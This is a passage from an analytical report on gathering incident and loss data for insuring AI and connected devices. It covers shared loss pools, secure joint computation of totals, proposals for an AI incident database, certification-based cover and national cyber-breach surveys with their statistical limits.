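Medicine has a better precedent for pooling insurers' files. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists started the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases and recorded each case on a standard form. By 1990 they had reviewed 1,541 claims and found that about a third involved breathing problems, many of which better monitoring could have prevented. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths, though the project doesn't explain the whole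 fall, because some hospitals were already adopting better monitors. The project also couldn't calculate how often anaesthesia harmed patients, because the files covered only cases that led to a claim.

### Adding up losses that nobody reveals

Members of a pool usually have to trust whoever runs it. *Secure joint computation* removes much of that need by letting firms calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures.

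Suppose hospitals A, B and C lost $600,000, $150,000 and nothing to triage errors last year. They work in thousands of dollars and agree to use arithmetic that starts again at 1,000, as a clock starts again at 12, so 1,600 becomes 600.

1. Each hospital splits its loss into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the last so that all three add up to its loss.
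2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.
3. Each hospital adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
4. The three announced results add up to the total loss.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 271 | 845 | 484 | 1,600 | 600 |
| From B | 902 | 333 | 915 | 2,150 | 150 |
| From C | 518 | 67 | 415 | 1,000 | 0 |
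| Announced | 691 | 245 | 814 | 1,750 | 750 |

The total is $750,000. Hospital C received 484 from A but can't learn anything about A's loss from that number, because whatever A had lost, C was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 999.

An actuary could get most of a risk estimate from four such totals: exposure, the number of incidents *N*, the sum of the losses *S* and the sum of the squared losses *Q*. The actuary can use them to calculate the frequency, the mean severity and the standard deviation of the losses, √(Q/N − (S/N)²), which is needed to work out how many claims are enough for a reliable estimate. The hospitals could also total their incidents in each of several cost bands so that the actuary can study very large losses.

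Researchers at MIT tried a related method on cyber risk with a system called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). Each company encrypts its data, a central computer adds up the data without decrypting it, and the companies must all cooperate to decrypt the result. In a pilot published in 2020, six large companies used SCRAM to compare how widely they had adopted 171 security measures and to add up the losses from 49 incidents according to which measures had failed. The largest losses were linked to failures to stop malware, to block unauthorised network connections and to manage security logs.

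The trial showed that companies would contribute data on their real losses if nobody else could see it. Its results are weak evidence of which measures work, because there were only 49 incidents across 171 measures, which leaves very few incidents for most measures. The companies also counted failures only where an incident had occurred, so the totals can't show how much a measure reduces risk.

Mathematical secrecy doesn't ensure that the inputs are accurate. If hospital A enters zero instead of 600, the total falls to $150,000 and nobody can tell. The same happens if A mistakenly enters its loss in dollars instead of thousands, because 600,000 becomes 0 in this arithmetic. Software can reject entries outside a plausible range, but it can't detect false entries within that range. An auditor could check a random sample of members' entries against their files, but that would let one outsider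 see them.

In a small group, members can also learn about each other's losses from the total alone. Hospital C lost nothing, so it knows that A and B lost $750,000 between them. Hospital A can subtract its own $600,000 and learn that B and C together lost $150,000. If the hospitals also published the number of incidents (two) and the sum of the squared losses, anyone could work out that the incidents cost $600,000 and $150,000, because no other pair of losses gives both sums.

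Comparing two totals can reveal one member's losses, even in a large pool. If 50 hospitals lost a total of $8.2 million, and adding one more hospital to the same calculation gives $8.8 million, the added hospital lost $600,000. A pool can prevent this by adding new members in groups and withholding some totals, but members then get less detail.

Secure computation also makes inconsistent definitions harder to find. If one member includes legal fees and another doesn't, the total mixes two kinds of loss. The manager of an ordinary pool might notice the difference in the records and ask about it. In a secure computation nobody sees the records, so the members have to agree on definitions beforehand. The companies in SCRAM could use an existing list of security measures, but hospitals have no equivalent list for triage errors.

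### Plans for an AI incident database

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, recommends a voluntary, anonymised AI incident database at NIST, modelled on ASRS. It also recommends that insurers build a shared database like CyberAcuView's and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. This 37-author paper is the industry report that CSIS cites in support of its own plan.

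Under CSIS's plan, published in September, companies could voluntarily report routine incidents to NIST in return for confidentiality and a safe harbour. They would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. CSIS thinks this requirement would probably need a new law, which could set the threshold and deadline for reporting and protect the reports from lawsuits and public records requests.

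The division resembles aviation's, where pilots may report a near miss but airlines must report a crash. It would also put the hospital's deaths and near misses in the same country's records, which ASRS alone would not do.

But CSIS expects too much of the voluntary track when it says that actuaries could begin to estimate base rates from the loss-frequency data the market would receive. ASRS has collected more than two million reports over 50 years, and the FAA and the National Research Council say it can't provide such rates. A NIST database would have the same problem unless companies also reported how much they used their systems and somebody measured what share of incidents they reported.

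The safe harbour is also harder to copy than CSIS suggests. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because it is the agency that would impose it. NIST doesn't fine hospitals or AI developers, so it has no penalties to waive. Other federal agencies could promise leniency, as White House officials urged them to in November, but they can't stop private lawsuits. CSIS says the voluntary track needs no legislation, but its proposal relies on legislation for the legal protections companies probably want most.

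An AI database would also have to handle identities differently. Once NASA has returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report, nobody can add to the record. That works for a near miss, but a malpractice claim may take three years to settle. NIST could give each reporter a random reference number, so that a hospital could add the cost of a claim later without giving its name.

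The Brussels think tank Bruegel has proposed a public EU registry of AI incidents as infrastructure for the insurance market, according to CSIS. Anyone could check the registry for duplicates and mistakes. But companies would have more reason to withhold incidents from it than from a confidential pool, so it would probably have to rely on compulsory reports.

CSIS calls the agreement between the industry group, Bruegel, Illinois's legislature and the critics Schwarcz and Wolff "a remarkable consensus". These parties agree that someone should collect incident data, but not on how. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports, while Illinois requires only the largest developers to report, and only critical safety incidents. Because both approaches are mandatory, they lend little support to a voluntary database.

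Some of the supporters also have an interest in the outcome. A public database would give insurers data they would otherwise have to pay for, and at least 14 of the blueprint's 37 authors work for insurance firms or brokers, including four at AIUC, which sells AI cover. Others work for Anthropic and OpenAI. The blueprint notes that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

CSIS discloses in its report that the non-profit Fathom sponsored it. Fathom developed the idea of licensed "independent verification organisations", which would check AI systems against safety standards, and CSIS recommends that governments license them. Someone from Fathom also co-wrote the blueprint. The two reports therefore shouldn't count as independent support for the database, though these ties don't make it a bad idea.

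### Insurance that requires certification

AIUC already collects some information by making it a condition of cover. Its customers must be certified against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside testers evaluate them every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Unlike a voluntary reporting scheme, AIUC knows which systems it insures, including those that never have an incident, and it will learn of claims because customers want to be paid. If it keeps the test results, it can eventually check whether systems with better scores have fewer losses. It could put those results into a shared pool, though it has a commercial reason to keep them private.

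It may take a long time to find out whether certification works. If certified systems had 3 incidents per 1,000 system-years and similar uncertified ones had 6, an analyst would need about 8,000 system-years of records from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison could still mislead, because careful companies may be more willing to seek certification. AIUC's own claims records include no uncertified group, since it requires every customer to be certified.

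Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that tests reduce the need for a loss history. Trout, who works for AIUC and is the blueprint's lead author, calls complaints about missing data "distracting and misleading" because insurers can test AI systems cheaply and already know what many lawsuits cost. He cites nuclear power, where insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. Their estimate proved roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one in 20,000.

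That is good evidence that insurers can sometimes judge a new risk well, but it is only one case. Finding out which estimate was better also required records of later incidents. Trout also wants insurers to standardise and share incident data, so he disagrees less with CSIS than the quotation suggests.

### Whether the market would manage alone

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did and doubt that it needs special help. They describe cyber insurance as a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That seems high, since US insurance regulators counted only about $9 billion of cyber premiums for 2024. CSIS concedes that there is some support for their view, because several insurers began selling AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help.

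CSIS replies that the market the optimists expect would arrive years or even decades sooner with better information. It adds that if the optimists are right, its proposed government backstop for catastrophic losses would cost nothing because it would never pay out. That second claim is too strong, because companies might take more risks if they expected the government to pay for a disaster, even if the disaster never came.

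The first point is plausible but hard to prove from cyber insurance, which became a large business without a common pool, because nobody can say how much faster it would have grown with one. The stronger argument for shared data is that insurers can profit without knowing which customers are safer. Trout notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall, and that a customer's size and industry are enough to set premiums in aggregate. An AI insurer could do the same and charge a careful hospital as much as a careless one of equal size.

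## National surveys and official statistics

Loss pools cover only their members, and reporting laws mostly produce records from firms that had an incident. A national statistical office could instead survey a random sample of all firms. Radanliev and colleagues (2021) argued that statistical offices can't plan the data collection needed for a quantitative risk estimate because countries' rules on the cyber risk of connected devices differ too much.

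Researchers compared 15 digital strategies, from Germany's Industrie 4.0 to Made in China 2025, and nine ways of assessing cyber risk. They found little in the strategies about collecting data on probabilities. Russia's strategy concentrates on creating markets, Japan's covers robots that have not yet been developed, and others leave risk assessment to working groups, test sites or blogs.

This is reasonable evidence that governments promoted connected devices without planning to measure the risk. It is much weaker evidence about statistical offices, because the researchers didn't compare what those offices collect or ask what prevents them from collecting more. Some of the 15 documents aren't national strategies, including one from an industry consortium and another from the G20.

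Several governments have measured cyber incidents for years despite their different rules. But Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Economic Impact of IoT Cyber Risk* that insurers lack the data to build actuarial tables for connected devices. National surveys haven't filled that gap, because they mostly count all kinds of cyber incidents together.

### What a statistical office adds

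A statistical office draws its sample from a *sampling frame*, a list of the population. If the list covers a country's 1.4 million businesses and the office surveys 2,000 of them at random, it can estimate how many of the 1.4 million had an incident, an estimate that a collection of news stories can't support.

A survey sample includes firms where nothing went wrong. In the earlier example, 200 hospitals ran version 4.1 of the triage tool without trouble, and a statistical office would survey some of them and ask how many patients the tool had ranked. But the office draws its sample from a list of firms, and no country has a similar list of AI systems or infusion pumps, so the office has to ask each firm which ones it uses.

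Statistical confidentiality is also stronger than most protections a loss pool can offer. If a US company keeps a copy of its answers to a Census Bureau survey, courts cannot admit that copy as evidence without the company's consent. If a hospital answered such a survey, a patient's lawyer could still demand its ordinary incident files, but the survey wouldn't give the lawyer any new evidence.

Some statistical offices, such as Statistics Canada, can compel firms to answer, while Britain's survey of cyber breaches is voluntary. Most offices also repeat their surveys with the same questions, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a real change than a change in what journalists noticed.

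### What the existing surveys have found

| Survey | Sample | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 2025/26 | 2,112 businesses answered, plus charities, schools, colleges and universities | 7%, or 13% without unusable and ineligible contacts | 43% of businesses identified a breach or attack in 12 months |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales, year to September 2016 | About 35,000 adults a year | Roughly 70% | About 2 million computer misuse offences |
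| Canadian Survey of Cyber Security and Cybercrime, 2017 | About 12,600 businesses with ten or more employees | About 86% | 21% of businesses affected |
| EU survey of technology use in businesses, 2024 | About 150,000 businesses with ten or more employees | Varies by country | About 22% had a security incident with consequences in 2023 |
| US National Computer Security Survey, 2005 | About 36,000 businesses | 23% | 67% of those that answered detected a cybercrime |

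The British figure is about twice the Canadian and European ones partly because it includes attacks that did no damage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 51% of affected businesses had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages meant to get people to reveal information or open a harmful file). Only 19% of affected businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, reported a bad outcome. The British survey also includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which the other two leave out.

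Response rates matter as much as definitions. Partial identification, which gave a range for the 250 hospitals earlier, also applies here. In Britain, 13% of the sample answered and 43% of those reported a breach, which is about 6% of the sample. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 87% had a breach, to 93%, if all of them did. The same calculation for Canada in 2017 gives 18% to 32%.

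Nobody believes the extreme values for Britain. DSIT expects the low response rate to have a negligible effect on reliability, though it acknowledges that organisations with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. The similarly adjusted response rate for businesses was higher before the pandemic, at 27%, so the survey now relies more on the assumption that firms that refuse resemble firms that answer.

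That assumption seemed too risky for the American survey, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics and the Department of Homeland Security sponsored and RAND carried out. Only 23% of businesses responded, so the Bureau of Justice Statistics decided that the answers couldn't support national estimates and published results only for the businesses that had replied.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales can be used to estimate the capture rate, the share of crimes that reach official records, because it asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre, recorded fewer than 5% as many computer misuse offences as the survey estimated.

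Complaint records also tend to leave out costs. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) examined French cybercrime complaints from 2016 to 2018 and found that more than 70% did not include the amount lost.

Official status also brings outside scrutiny. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) judged the British figures clear and insightful, but criticised how DSIT explains their uncertainty and recommended that it state the margin of error plainly. For a result near 50%, that margin is 2.6 percentage points either way, which accounts for random sampling error but not for any bias from firms refusing to take part.

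The hospital's insurer would learn little from any of these surveys. The British survey excludes public-sector organisations other than schools, colleges and universities, so it omits public hospitals. All of the surveys measure cyber incidents, which usually don't include wrong triage rankings.

### Surveys of AI use

Statistical offices have started to collect rough exposure data for AI. In the EU survey, the share of businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. An earlier edition found that 29% used connected devices in 2021.

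Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and roughly 10% said yes. In late 2025 it began to ask about use in any business function, and the share rose to more than 15%. An analyst who divided incidents by the number of AI users would have seen the apparent risk drop sharply because of the new wording alone.

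DSIT's latest survey, which added questions about AI, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of these had security practices to manage the risks. The 31% is a poor measure of exposure because it includes firms that are only considering AI and can't yet have an incident with it. Even a count of actual users wouldn't distinguish a shop that uses AI to translate emails from a hospital that uses it to rank patients.

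The data on American hospitals are better. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records system. The 79% figure is useful for estimating accumulation because a few companies supply most of these systems. Only 61% of the hospitals with models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients.

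The AI questions in the British, EU and US business surveys cover use, purposes and precautions, but not incidents or losses. Some private surveys cover losses, but the results are hard to interpret. In 2025 the consultancy EY asked 975 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue about losses from AI-related risks, and 99% said their company had suffered some. The answers depend on what each executive counted as a loss, and they give insurers no information about small firms.

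### The proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics

In March 2020 the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to devise a strategy for cyber defence, proposed a permanent Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The bureau would have collected and published data on cyber incidents, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does on jobs.

Senator Angus King, who co-chaired the commission, sought to create the bureau at the Department of Commerce through an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. A separate Senate bill in 2021 would have required cyber insurers and firms that investigate incidents to send the bureau data every 180 days. This would have given it data on the costs and causes of incidents, which household and business surveys measure badly.

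It would also have missed many victims. In Britain, only 47% of businesses say they have any insurance against cyber risks, and many of the rest would not hire an investigator. The bureau could have used a survey to estimate how many incidents the insurers' data left out.

Congress has not created it. CSC 2.0, the commission's successor, considers progress unlikely in its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) because President Trump removed senior statistical officials and the public temporarily lost access to some government data. These events could matter even if Congress did act, because a company that doubts a statistical office's independence will also doubt its promise of confidentiality.

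### One false answer

Surveys measure losses much less reliably than they measure how many people had an incident. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about cybercrime to estimate total losses for a population of 200 million. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate. Florêncio and Herley (2016) used this example in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* to argue that nobody should trust existing estimates of cybercrime losses.

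A US Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft in 2006 shows how much a few answers can change a loss estimate. The survey reached about 4,900 people. The agency discarded two answers, including a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property, and estimated total losses at $15.6 billion. Keeping the two answers would have added $37.3 billion and eliminated the apparent drop in 2006 between the agency's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008.

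Florêncio and Herley argue that such reporting errors push estimates up, because someone who lost $100 can understate the loss by at most $100 but can exaggerate it without limit. That holds for reported amounts, but other errors can push estimates down. The worst-hit firms may refuse to answer, as DSIT suspects, and a small sample often contains none of the very large losses.

A simple count is safer because one false "yes" among 1,000 answers changes the result by only 0.1 percentage points. An error that small hardly matters when 43% of businesses answer yes, but it matters when incidents are rare. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run triage tools and three have an incident in a year. If 1% of the others misunderstand the question and report one, the survey will show about 13 incidents, more than four times the true number.

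Refusals distort rare events too. If a fraction *v* of victims and a fraction *u* of non-victims respond, then for a rare event:

estimated rate ≈ true rate × (v / u)

If hospitals with an incident are half as likely to answer as other hospitals, the survey will find about half the true rate. A larger sample wouldn't help, because hospitals with an incident would still be half as likely to answer.

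### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to survey more of the large firms. In a British survey, 2,112 businesses represent about 1.4 million, so the average answer counts 671 times, and a falsely reported loss of £1 million would add £671 million to the national total. If every firm in the largest size group is surveyed and answers, each of their answers counts once, and the same mistake adds only £1 million. The US Federal Reserve does something similar for household wealth. In one survey, it sampled 3,824 households at random and another 438 from two very rich groups.

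This works best when large losses happen mostly to large firms. A clinic with ten staff could also face a multimillion-dollar claim over an AI error, and the survey would still count its answer hundreds of times to represent other small firms.

Surveys can also report medians, which one extreme answer hardly changes. DSIT stopped publishing average costs this year and now gives the median and other percentiles. For a business's most disruptive breach, the median cost was £0, and 95% of businesses put the cost at £4,000 or less. These figures describe ordinary breaches well, but an insurer can't set a premium from them. If the largest loss in a survey of 1,000 affected firms were £5 million instead of £5,000, the median and 95th percentile would stay the same, but the average would rise by about £5,000.

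Florêncio and Herley suggest checking the ratio of the average to the median, since a high ratio means a few answers dominate the total. With a median of £0, an analyst can calculate that ratio only for the firms that had losses.

An office can also check suspicious answers. For example, DSIT's interviewers query any ransom payment below £10. To catch typing errors, its questionnaire once limited the number of incidents a firm could enter to 999, but 12 respondents tried to enter a higher number. DSIT has since raised several of these limits to 9,999. A limit on losses could also exclude a real disaster along with the mistakes.

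Telephoning the firms with the largest losses and asking for invoices would be better, and it would be affordable because there would be few of them. In the triage example, the office would have to call only 13 hospitals to find the ten false reports. To find hospitals that had wrongly answered "no", it would also have to check a sample of those that gave that answer. Some firms would have nothing to show, because only 62% of British businesses that had a breach kept an internal record of it.

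If a firm agreed, the office could also match the firm's answers to its insurer's claims file and replace guessed losses with the amounts paid. This would work only for insured losses above the policy's excess, so the office would still need the firm's own figures for other losses.

Larger samples improve estimates of common losses, but the samples needed for rare losses soon become impractically large. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022) surveyed 11,953 Americans, far more than most earlier academic studies. A sample that size would still include only about 24 victims of a crime that affects 0.2% of people a year. Florêncio and Herley calculate that measuring phishing losses as accurately as credit card fraud would take more than a million respondents.

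None of these remedies makes a survey suitable for measuring disasters. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion. A random sample would probably miss the company. If the sample included it and its answer counted 671 times, a loss of £1 billion would become £671 billion. A firm bankrupted by an attack couldn't answer. Investigators should study each disaster individually and add its cost to the survey's estimate for ordinary losses, without counting it twice.

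### A short module on AI and connected devices

A national statistics office could add nine questions to a survey it already runs, which would be much cheaper than starting a new one. The questions would cover incidents, exposure and costs over the previous 12 months.

| Question | What an analyst could do with the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. For which of these tasks did you use AI: advising customers, making decisions about people, care or safety, or acting without a person's approval? | Separate risky uses from minor ones |
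| 2. For the main use, about how many cases or tasks did it handle in a typical week? | Calculate exposure |
| 3. About how many connected devices of each listed type did you have in use? | Calculate exposure for devices |
| 4. How many separate events occurred in which AI or a device contributed to harm or loss? | Estimate frequency |
| 5. How many serious errors did staff catch before they did harm? | Count near misses |
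| 6. What did the costliest event cost you in repairs, lost income, legal fees and payments to others? | Study severity |
| 7. What did all the other events cost together? | Complete the total |
| 8. Which supplier's product was involved, and did the same fault affect its other customers? | Study accumulation |
| 9. Did you record the costliest event, report it or claim for it, and may we see the claim? | Measure capture rates and check costs |

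The office should accept ranges for questions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and keep "none" separate from "don't know". It would also have to tell respondents how to count events. For example, a faulty update that disables 40 locks is one event.

Finding the right person to answer may be the hardest part. DSIT interviews whoever is most responsible for cyber security, but that person may not know about triage errors or even about the devices. Security experts told Radanliev and colleagues that in most cases nobody tells them when a new connected device is installed. A hospital would probably need to send questions 4 and 5 to its patient safety staff.

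Interview length is another constraint. The British survey already takes about 24 minutes, and DSIT dropped a proposed question on AI partly to save time. DSIT could give the module to a random half of respondents, as it does with some other questions, or include it every second year. Testing the wording first would also help, since in a trial of the latest survey respondents struggled with the word "pseudonymisation" and some interviewers couldn't pronounce it.

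The sample would be large enough for broad estimates. Suppose a quarter of businesses use AI in one of the listed ways and 2% of those have an incident in a year. In a survey of 10,000 businesses, about 2,500 would use AI in these ways and about 50 of them would report an incident, so the 95% range for the true share would be about 1.5% to 2.6%. In a survey of 2,112 businesses, about 11 would report an incident, and the range would be about 1.0% to 3.7%.

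A general business survey would include too few hospitals to estimate the incident rate for triage tools, so the hospital's insurer would want the module in a survey of hospitals instead. If 1,000 hospitals with triage tools answered every year, and the true rate was 3 incidents per 1,000 system-years, they would report about 15 incidents in five years. The insurer could then estimate that the rate was between 1.7 and 4.9 per 1,000, but by then most of the hospitals would probably be running a newer version of the tool.
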